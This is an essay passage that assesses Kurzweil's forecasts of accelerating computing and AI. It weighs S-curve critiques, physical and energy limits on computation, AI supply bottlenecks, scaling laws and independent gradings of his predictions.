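Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster to whom Kurzweil was replying in 2012, accepts the chain of S-curves but thinks that the whole chain follows a larger S-curve, which levels off in its turn. He gives the discovery of the stable chemical elements as an example, with four phases of growth inside one S-curve that lasted three centuries. The equation for such a curve is

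dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

where X is the quantity that grows, α its early growth rate and M the ceiling. Growth depends on both how much there already is and how much room is left. If p is the share of the ceiling reached so far, an exponential that matched the curve at the start is now too high by p/(1 − p). At 1 per cent of the ceiling the difference is 1 per cent, which nobody would notice. At 13 per cent of the ceiling it is 15 per cent, and Modis thinks most people would notice that. He argues that a technology which has already changed society must be at least a tenth of the way to its ceiling, and so can't have much more than a tenfold increase left.

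Modis also suggests a way to estimate how far along the larger curve a technology is. The small S-curves inside it last longest in the middle and become shorter towards the end. If new products replace old ones three times as often as they used to, he estimates the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil takes faster turnover as a sign of acceleration, so they would make opposite forecasts from the same observation.

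Modis's forecasts have not been very accurate. Applying the method to Microsoft Windows, he judged the technology 69 to 80 per cent exhausted by 2012. Windows XP had lasted longest and later versions were being replaced sooner, but Windows 10 then lasted more than six years, longer than XP. He expected the number of transistors per microprocessor to grow at most another eightfold. The doubling that Liu describes would give a 64-fold increase in twelve years, though she counts whole packages, which can hold several chips. He also expected internet use to level off at 72 per cent of Americans and, for the time being, at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union, but it has risen well above both levels.

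The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. When Modis fitted world population data from the 20th century, he got a curve that flattens out within the next hundred years. With two thousand years of data, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, and gave that figure an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. Forecasters still use the approach, and *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fits a series of S-curves to the development of AI.

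He did better with milestones. Modis had compiled much of the data behind Kurzweil's charts of world-changing events, and he fitted both kinds of curve to 28 of them. The exponential implied five more by 2021, while the S-curve implied that the next would come in 2033. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) judges that none of the five has appeared, though he is assessing his own forecast. Someone who ranks large language models with the internet would count one, which is still four fewer than the exponential implied.

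Kurzweil dismissed most of Modis's examples, which included car accidents and AIDS deaths, because they aren't information technologies. He called the larger S-curve irrelevant, but he did not deny that computing has a ceiling. He estimated that physics allows a further trillions-fold improvement, about as much as computing has achieved so far. If the remaining factor is one trillion, an exponential and an S-curve would stay within 15 per cent of each other for the next 37 doublings, and Modis's objection would hardly matter this century. If the remaining factor is only ten, the two curves should already be diverging. Fitting curves to past prices can't settle which factor is right, because a ceiling a trillion-fold away would leave no trace in the data.

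## Physical limits and supply bottlenecks

Physics gives better evidence about the limits of computing than past prices do, because every computer has a finite mass and a finite supply of energy. Kurzweil accepted this in 2001, but he called the resources behind an evolutionary process "relatively unbounded" and expected computing to keep growing until our civilisation had filled the universe with intelligence. His 2005 book supports the claim with a physical upper limit on how fast any computer can run and a proof from physics that computers can, in principle, calculate without using up energy.

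Both results are about the most computing that the laws of physics allow. A bottleneck, meaning a shortage of something needed now, may hold growth back for years while that limit is still far off. Suppose the electricity available to AI grows by 30 per cent a year, and chips do 30 per cent more calculations per unit of energy each year. Total AI computing then can't grow by more than 69 per cent a year, however many chips the factories make. Kurzweil's physics may be right, but it can't be used to predict this kind of shortage.

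### The ultimate laptop

Kurzweil's upper limit comes from Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, asked how fast a computer could run if it weighed one kilogram and filled one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Every logical operation is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can do at most

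2E / πħ operations per second.

By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which limits a one-kilogram computer to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each processor then runs more slowly.

To reach this limit, the laptop would have to turn all its mass into energy, which Kurzweil compared to a thermonuclear explosion. So he also estimated what a cool machine could do. A kilogram of rock contains about 10^25 atoms. He credited them with 10^27 bits of information, each changing 10^15 times a second, so the rock would do 10^42 calculations per second if someone could organise those changes into useful work. He expected engineers to end up somewhere between the two figures. Lloyd was more cautious, writing that nobody can guarantee that computers will ever reach such limits, and that Moore's law is "a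 law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

Kurzweil's 2001 formula eventually exceeds even these limits. It gives about 2 × 10^43 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2080, more than the cool one-kilogram computer can do, and it passes Lloyd's limit for a kilogram around 2090. By 2100, a computer running at Lloyd's limit would need a mass of 42,000 tonnes to match what the formula predicts for $1,000. The formula therefore contradicts Kurzweil's claim that the limits of matter and energy are irrelevant this century.

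The claim holds if the growth rate stays constant instead of increasing. He reports a doubling about every 1.3 years since 2005. At that pace, $1,000 would not buy an ultimate laptop's worth of computing until around 2180, which fits his remark that the limits will become an issue within a couple of centuries.

### The heat from an erased bit

Energy sets a much nearer limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat whenever it loses information. For example, the logical operation AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both of them are 1. If the answer is 0, three different pairs of inputs could have led to it, and the answer alone doesn't tell you which. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum for each erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is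 the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Analysts still measure AI computing in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that the H100 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes 7 × 10^−13 joules, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum. Newer chips use less energy per operation, but the savings are far too small to change the comparison.

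The chip is less wasteful than this suggests, because one operation erases many bits. To multiply two 16-bit numbers, a chip compares every bit of one with every bit of the other and adds up the results, erasing information at almost every step. It also has to fetch the numbers and synchronize its circuits. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and completes 1.83 billion cycles a second, which works out at about 148,000 transistors for each operation. Ho and colleagues assume that about a tenth of the transistors typically switch in any cycle, so an operation involves roughly 15,000 switches. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses about 16,000 times the minimum energy per bit.

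Engineers can't close all of that gap either. At Landauer's minimum, random heat would keep flipping the bits, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. That leaves room for a 160- to 1,600-fold improvement, unless engineers find ways to do the same operation with fewer switches.

Kurzweil proposes reversible computing as a way around Landauer's limit. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing information. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to its starting state. Landauer's limit applies only when information is lost, so such a computer could in principle use almost no energy. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) likewise states that no known law of classical physics sets a minimum for the energy reversible computing requires.

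Kurzweil acknowledged two exceptions, since copying out the answer and correcting errors both give off some heat. One error in every ten billion operations would limit the saving to a factor of ten billion, which would still be enormous.

The practical difficulties are more serious. A circuit has to switch gradually to recover the energy stored in a transistor instead of losing it as heat, and Ho and colleagues think this would require a substantial redesign of the chip. The gains so far have been modest. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* gives the example of the 2012 Piledriver processors, which cut total consumption by 24 per cent by recycling energy in the clock circuit. Nobody yet mass-produces a fully reversible processor.

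### How far ordinary silicon can go

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient silicon chips could become without such a redesign by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them. The energy for charging wires is harder to reduce. It depends on the wire's length, its capacitance per centimetre and the square of the voltage, and the capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Smaller transistors would shorten the wires, and lower voltages would help even more, but at very low voltages a circuit's on and off states can't be reliably distinguished.

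Nobody knows the best achievable value for any of these quantities, so the researchers gave each one a range and drew thousands of random combinations. Their central estimate is that silicon can become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times would be unsurprising.

The energy efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 21 years from 2023, to about 2044, and the wider range puts the limit between about 2037 and 2050. Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045, so his forecast requires a successor to ordinary silicon by roughly the time he expects progress to be fastest. Faster progress before then would reach the limit sooner.

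The same estimate puts a rough ceiling on price-performance. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and the price of electricity stayed the same, the cost of a calculation would fall 11-fold. Multiplying this by the 200-fold gain in efficiency gives a maximum improvement of about 2,200-fold. This is much more than the tenfold gain that Modis would allow a mature technology, but a tiny fraction of the trillions-fold gain that Kurzweil expects from physics. An improvement of 2,200-fold is about 11 doublings, which would take 14 years at Kurzweil's recent rate and about 41 at the rate that Coyle and Hampton measured for graphics processors after 2015.

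The estimate leaves out reversible, optical and analogue chips, carbon nanotubes, and in-memory computing, so it doesn't contradict Kurzweil. But the remaining trillions are available only if one of those alternatives works and replaces conventional chips.

### What AI runs short of first

AI developers will probably face shortages long before they reach any of these limits. The number of calculations used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that few technologies have ever grown this fast. Mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its peak in the 1980s, and human genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015.

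Sevilla and colleagues (2024) examined four possible constraints on AI training runs: power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that this would be 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles. The estimate assumes that companies would be willing to pay for such a run, which they may not be.

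**Power.** AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difficulty is supplying so much power in a few places. In a joint paper with EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI expects each of the largest training runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt. An earlier projection, which PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, was that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Under that projection, the chips and money would be obtainable, but power would be the likely obstacle.

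Chip efficiency is improving too slowly to offset the growing power needs of the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If energy efficiency continues to double every 2.7 years, the largest data centre's power supply has to double about every nine months to sustain that growth. A company can build the data centre itself in a year or two, but transmission lines and large power stations often take longer, and the grid operator has to approve the connection.

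Developers can partly avoid the problem by spreading the work over several sites. This is easiest for inference (running finished models), since different sites can serve different users. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each use about a third of AI's power, so only part of the demand has to be in one place.

To finish an AI chip, its maker must join the processor to stacks of memory, a step called packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity can therefore hold up production, and a manufacturer that gains capacity for making processors may still be unable to sell more AI chips.

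Supply has still grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom's shipments of the tensor processing units it helps Google design rose by about 65 per cent in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Across all makers, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

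If training runs grow fourfold a year and the supply of chips 2.5-fold, the largest runs must take a rising share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, so they could expand three- to fivefold by buying everyone else's share. If all their uses of computing grew as fast as training, they would need all the world's AI computing in about three years. But the other buyers want more computing too. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

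Language models learn mostly from text written by people, and the supply of that text grows much more slowly than training compute, which has been growing about fourfold a year. By a common rule of thumb, training data should grow with the square root of training compute, so a run with 10,000 times as much compute needs about 100 times as much data. Developers can add images, video, text written by other models, and practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it is less clear how much human writing these can replace.

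**Delay.** Training steps have to happen in order because each one adjusts the model that the next one starts from. If each step takes at least one second, a 90-day run can fit at most 7.8 million steps, even with unlimited chips. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond some point the extra data adds little. Distance between chips adds to the delay. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100, so a signal to another building takes hundreds of cycles or more.

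According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI paper, training on current hardware becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations, because the chips spend more time moving data than calculating, and latency becomes a hard limit at around 2 × 10^31. The run that Sevilla and colleagues thought feasible for 2030 lies between these thresholds, so developers could probably do it, but much of the hardware they paid for would sit idle unless they found better ways to organise the work.

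### Can spending keep rising?

More money can relieve most of these shortages, and in the equations behind Kurzweil's law, the rate of progress rises only because people spend more on computing. In 2005 he forecast modest growth in that spending, from more than $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030, or about 10 per cent a year.

Spending has risen much faster than that. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Not all of this pays for AI, but the figure covers only four companies. Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing would attract more money as it became more useful, but he underestimated how much.

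But spending cannot grow by 77 per cent a year for long. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The table shows how soon the four companies' spending would reach various shares of world output if it kept growing at this rate and output stayed the same.

| Share of world output | Annual spending | Years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 per cent | $725 billion | 0 |
| 2 per cent | $2.4 trillion | 2.1 |
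| 5 per cent | $6 trillion | 3.7 |
| 10 per cent | $12 trillion | 4.9 |
| 25 per cent (about all investment of every kind) | $30 trillion | 6.5 |
| 100 per cent | $120 trillion | 8.9 |

If world output grew by 5 per cent a year in money terms, the last figure would become 9.8 years. The earlier rows matter more, because nobody will stop building houses and roads to make room for data centres. The growth rate of spending would have to fall well before spending reached a quarter of world output. Even 5 per cent of world output, which spending would reach in about four years, would be an extraordinary sum for one technology.

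Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the capital spending of these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, and lenders and shareholders can change their minds in less time than it takes to build a power station. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that growth will continue to the end of the decade, but it lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

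Some AI developers are increasing their spending even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is now growing fourfold a year. At that pace, annual spending of $40 billion would grow to match the four companies' entire 2026 budget in about two years and world output in less than six.

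A slowdown in spending would considerably slow the growth of AI computing, because spending accounts for most of that growth in recent years. If the total computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and spending grows 1.77-fold, cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. The comparison is rough, because the companies also spend on buildings and on computing unrelated to AI. But it suggests that if spending levelled off, new capacity would double about every two years instead of every nine months. Computing would still grow exponentially, at a pace closer to the traditional Moore's law.

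AI could raise the ceiling on spending by making the whole economy grow faster, but forecasts of its effect on growth vary widely. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) describe the range in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Some economists expect AI to add a few per cent to output over a decade, while forecasters who assume that machines will replace human workers and researchers expect explosive growth. If the lower forecasts are right, spending has to slow by the early 2030s. The higher forecasts would allow spending to keep growing for longer, but they assume that AI becomes as capable as people, so Kurzweil can't use them as independent evidence that it will.

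### Higher prices and substitutes

Economists usually answer forecasts of shortage by arguing that when something becomes scarce, its price rises, so producers make more of it and buyers use less or find a substitute. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation, and he won. Metal prices fluctuate a good deal, so he might have lost over a different decade, but the world has not run out of any of the five.

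The reply works well for electricity. Electricity makes up only about 9 per cent of the combined cost of an H100 chip and the power it uses. Tripling the price of power would therefore raise the cost of AI computing by 18 per cent, which many buyers would pay. They can afford on-site gas turbines, batteries or a location far from any city, all of which would be too expensive for most industries. The constraint on electricity is mainly the time it takes to build the supply.

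Engineers also find ways to use less of what is scarce. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. But such savings don't necessarily reduce demand. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, a factory that becomes more efficient usually uses the savings to produce more, so more efficient chips could leave the electricity grid just as stretched.

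The reply is weaker as a defence of Kurzweil's law, because he measures progress in calculations per dollar and substitutes arrive in response to higher prices. While buyers wait for new memory factories or power lines, they get fewer calculations for their money than they otherwise would, even if the shortage is temporary. This partly explains why the cost of ordinary processors rose on one of Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks after 2015.

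## Whether more computing brings more intelligence

Kurzweil cares about the price of computing mainly because he expects it to lead to machine intelligence, and he never claimed that cheap hardware would be enough by itself. The step from one to the other, as Kurzweil set it out in 2001, needs four premises:

1. Computers will match the processing capacity of the human brain at an affordable price.
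2. The rest of human intelligence consists of how the brain organises its processing and what it has learned, and a machine can have both.
3. Researchers will find out how to organise the machine. His "most compelling scenario" was to copy the brain's design, first by scanning thin slices of a frozen brain and later, by around 2030, by sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one.
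4. A machine that reaches human level will soon go past it, because it is faster, remembers perfectly and can copy what it knows to other machines. His example was a research computer that took years to learn to recognise speech. Anyone could then download the result in seconds.

Kurzweil's dates depend mostly on premise 3. For the dates to hold, researchers must find the software on schedule, not just eventually. He thought they would, because brain scanners were improving exponentially too.

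### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this premise in an October 2011 essay for *MIT Technology Review*. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they saw three possible sources for the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought none of these would produce human-level AI by 2045.

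Their main argument, which they called the complexity brake, was that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011), because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. If each discovery takes more work than the last, better tools may only keep discoveries coming at the same pace.

Allen and Greaves argued that duplicating a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan shows where the parts are and not what they do. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* uses their comparison with a bird, whose flight couldn't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. On building intelligence from scratch, they pointed out that the AI programs of 2011 were brittle and gave nonsensical answers outside their specialities. Children acquire general knowledge first and specialise later, whereas AI researchers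 had built narrow experts and hoped to combine them. Allen and Greaves didn't rule out a singularity by 2045, but they thought it would take breakthroughs that nobody could predict from a trend.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had ignored his 2005 book, which he had written to answer such criticism, including the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". His best evidence on software was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, so the algorithms roughly doubled in efficiency every year.

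The example shows that software can improve exponentially, and faster than hardware. But it is a single favourable case, and the problem had an exact mathematical definition from the start. Nobody could define intelligence that way, so researchers might not know which algorithm to improve.

Kurzweil argued that most of the brain's wiring must come from learning and from rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, because the brain has far more connections than the genome could list one by one. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes of information, which he thought would compress to about 50 million, with perhaps half of that describing the brain. He said Allen and Greaves wrote as if scientists would have to decipher every structure separately.

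This is a good argument about the length of the brain's design, but a short design can still be very hard to work out. The 25 million bytes also leave out the living cell that the genome needs in order to do anything.

A simpler reply, from Cannon (2011) in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, was that people can simulate a system they don't understand, so the complexity brake might slow neuroscience without slowing AI. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but the objection turned out to be right for a different reason.

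### What happened after 2011

Neuroscience has gone much as Allen and Greaves expected. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they still couldn't derive all of the worm's behaviour from the diagram, a small-scale example of the bird problem. In 2024 a large collaboration finished mapping the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and no one is using robots in the capillaries to scan it.

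AI advanced without developers needing to know in detail how the brain works. Artificial neurons, an idea from the 1940s, loosely imitate real ones. Developers train a large neural network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it to make whatever succeeded more likely. They don't program in the rules of grammar or the facts of chemistry.

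Kurzweil had listed something close to this in 2001, as an alternative to scanning. He suggested training massively parallel neural networks to understand language, expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and proposed having them read all the world's literature. This was a remarkably good forecast of language models, and roughly on time. He was also right that a short design could produce a complicated mind-like system by learning, since a few hundred lines of code can define and train a small language model. But he was wrong to prefer scanning. He was also impressed by networks with highly detailed models of neurons, whereas the networks that succeeded use very crude ones.

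Allen and Greaves were wrong to treat understanding a mind as a requirement for building one. Their complexity brake applies to people who want to explain a mind, and researchers trying to explain trained networks now face a similar difficulty. But they were right that hardware wouldn't produce the software by itself. By Kurzweil's estimate, 20 H100 chips, which cost about $600,000 in 2023, have the computing capacity of a brain. AI companies have owned many thousands of times that much computing without matching people at everything. Allen and Greaves's remark about children has also proved apt, since language models learn broadly first and specialise afterwards.

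### Scaling laws

The faster the difficulty rises, the more it slows the growth of intelligence. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist whom Gwern quotes, suggested that the difficulty of creating a mind might rise with the square or the cube of its intelligence, or even exponentially. Suppose that the resources for AI double every year. If the difficulty rises with the square, intelligence doubles only every two years. If the difficulty rises exponentially, intelligence increases by only a fixed amount each year.

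Nobody has a unit of intelligence that would settle whether more computing brings more of it. Researchers can, however, measure how well a language model predicts text. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because human writing isn't fully predictable, so the useful measure is how far a model's error exceeds that minimum. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates this excess error to the size of the model, the amount of data or the training compute.

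Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. If developers divide their compute between model size and data in the best way, the fitted formula implies that

excess error is proportional to (training compute)^−0.154.

Each doubling of compute then cuts the excess error by about 10 per cent, whatever the starting point. Halving the excess error takes about 90 times as much compute, and halving it twice takes more than 8,000 times as much. The exponent is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed the same experiments, and its fit lowers the factor of 90 to about 50.

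The table follows a series of models whose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so each tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. The excess error starts at 1. The score comes from an invented test on which a model gains one point each time its excess error falls by 30 per cent. The last column gives the longest task that each model would finish half the time. It assumes that the first model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of the steps in a task, that the mistake rate falls in proportion to the excess error, and that one mistake ruins the task.

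| Training compute | Years | Excess error | Score | Longest task (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 69 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1 | 98 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.49 | 2 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.35 | 3 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.24 | 4 | 285 |

All the columns describe the same models. The excess error falls by less with each row, which looks like diminishing returns. The score rises by one point per row, so a chart of it would be a straight line. The length of the task grows exponentially, by about 42 per cent per row, because a model that makes half as many mistakes can go about twice as far before making its first. People who disagree about whether AI progress is slowing, steady or exponential may therefore be looking at different measures of the same progress.

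None of the columns grows faster than exponentially, even though compute increases 10,000-fold. If compute grows at a constant rate, a scaling law of this kind produces exponential progress at most. The rising rate in Kurzweil's law would require the growth of compute to speed up, or better algorithms to make up the difference.

The example is much tidier than real AI development. Developers can't tell from prediction error which skills a model will acquire, and reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Scaling laws are also only patterns in data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) reports that some of the patterns held over an impressive range of more than seven orders of magnitude, but no theory guarantees that they will hold over the next one.

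### Growth in compute and algorithms

Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. The later rate is about fourfold growth a year, close to the more recent estimate of four- to fivefold. At 4.5-fold a year, the 90-fold increase needed to halve the excess error takes about three years.

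A developer with a fixed budget, relying only on cheaper computing, would need 24 years to achieve the same increase at the rate that Coyle and Hampton measured for graphics processors after 2015, and more than eight years at Kurzweil's own recent rate. Most of the extra compute has come from larger budgets, so the recent progress of AI is weaker evidence for Kurzweil's price curve than it might seem.

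Developers have also improved algorithmic efficiency, reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that efficiency improves by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no progress, while a factor of 50 would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to $2 million after a year.

Other estimates are mostly lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a 1.7-fold improvement a year in image recognition between 2012 and 2019. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated 2.8-fold a year for language models, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. The later figures are higher, which could mean that progress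 is accelerating, but the studies measure different skills by different methods and the ranges overlap.

If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, the combined effect equals a 27-fold increase in compute each year, and the excess error halves in about 1.4 years. Across the full range for algorithmic improvement, from 1-fold (none) to 50-fold a year, halving takes between ten months and three years. Forecasters who extrapolate from training compute alone leave out algorithmic progress, which may account for more than half of the total but has not been measured well.

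These estimates count against Allen and Greaves's view that software, unlike hardware, doesn't improve exponentially. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) lends their view some support. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 on small models and found that together they contributed surprisingly little. Most of the gain came from the transformer, a network design Google researchers published in 2017, and its advantage over the older design grew with the amount of compute. The smooth average of several-fold improvement a year may therefore come largely from one breakthrough that no trend line predicted and that helped only developers who could afford big models.

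### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil's predictions for specific years are a separate test of how well he infers what machines can do from hardware trends. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists predictions for 2009 and 2019, and several people have graded them.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the 2009 list into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that nine volunteers rated 42 per cent of the statements as true or weakly true and 46 per cent as false or weakly false. For a second group, which a colleague recruited separately, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent.

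For 2019 he used 105 statements and 34 assessors, who made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results and some of the worst misses, including a prediction of phone calls with three-dimensional images convincing enough to pass for a person in the room.

| Grading | Statements | True or mostly true | Undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
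| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, second group | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2009, Kurzweil himself | 147 | 86% | – | 14% (12% "partially correct") |
| 2019, Armstrong's assessors | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil (2010) reviewed his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 115 of 147 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He thought the second category fair because he had made predictions for decades rather than single years. He also read his own words generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people wore iPods as pins and carried phones in their pockets.

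Even the number of predictions depends on how they are counted. An earlier count by Kurzweil, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, found only 108 in the same book and rated 89 of them entirely correct. The programmer Dan Luu graded a different list, from Wikipedia, and found 7 per cent accuracy. Luu accuses Kurzweil of overstating his evidence as well as his results. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The actual annual increase then was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

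A percentage of correct predictions also means little without some idea of how hard they were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told assessors to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was. The prediction they judged most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. But specific claims about technology 20 years ahead are usually false, so someone who gets a quarter of them right may be doing well. Armstrong suspected that most people's predictions would have been much worse.

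Independent graders agree that Kurzweil is less accurate than he thinks, and that he did worse over twenty years than over ten. One reader who reviewed his 2019 predictions in 2020 added that his errors, like the one about nanotubes, were mainly about hardware and biology. His forecasts about software were more accurate, although speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had become good enough only in the previous few years. If that is right, the overall score makes his predictions about AI look less reliable than they are.

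### Human-level AI by 2029

In 2005, Kurzweil said in *So what is the singularity?* that he expected machines to match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within 25 years. He has kept to 2029 ever since. Marcus (2024), in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, published an email in which Kurzweil defined the goal as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. Kurzweil said that writing as well as the best poets was a higher standard and might take longer. He still stood by 2029 in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu).

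The word "any" makes this forecast demanding, because a single persistent weakness would make it false. AI models now do better than most educated people at many tasks, including hard mathematics and programming, but they still need human help with many long projects. People could argue for years over whether a particular failure counts against the forecast.

A more definite test is Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. The rules are much stricter than those of the short chats in which programs have already fooled people. Three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two of the judges and be ranked at least as human as two of the three volunteers. In July 2025, traders on the prediction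 site Manifold gave Kurzweil a 60 per cent chance of winning (*Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*).

Winning the bet wouldn't prove the broader forecast, since a program could hold a convincing conversation for two hours and still be unable to run a laboratory. The program could also fail for irrelevant reasons, such as answering too quickly or knowing too much.

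Kurzweil's record suggests allowing for some delay. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI by 2029. If his predictions tend to come true ten years late, it would arrive in 2039, and if they take twice as long as he expects, it would arrive in 2059. However, AI companies have spent far more on computing than he assumed, so his date for AI could prove more accurate than his dates for the price of computing.

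## What an AI winter is, and what fell in the 1970s and late 1980s

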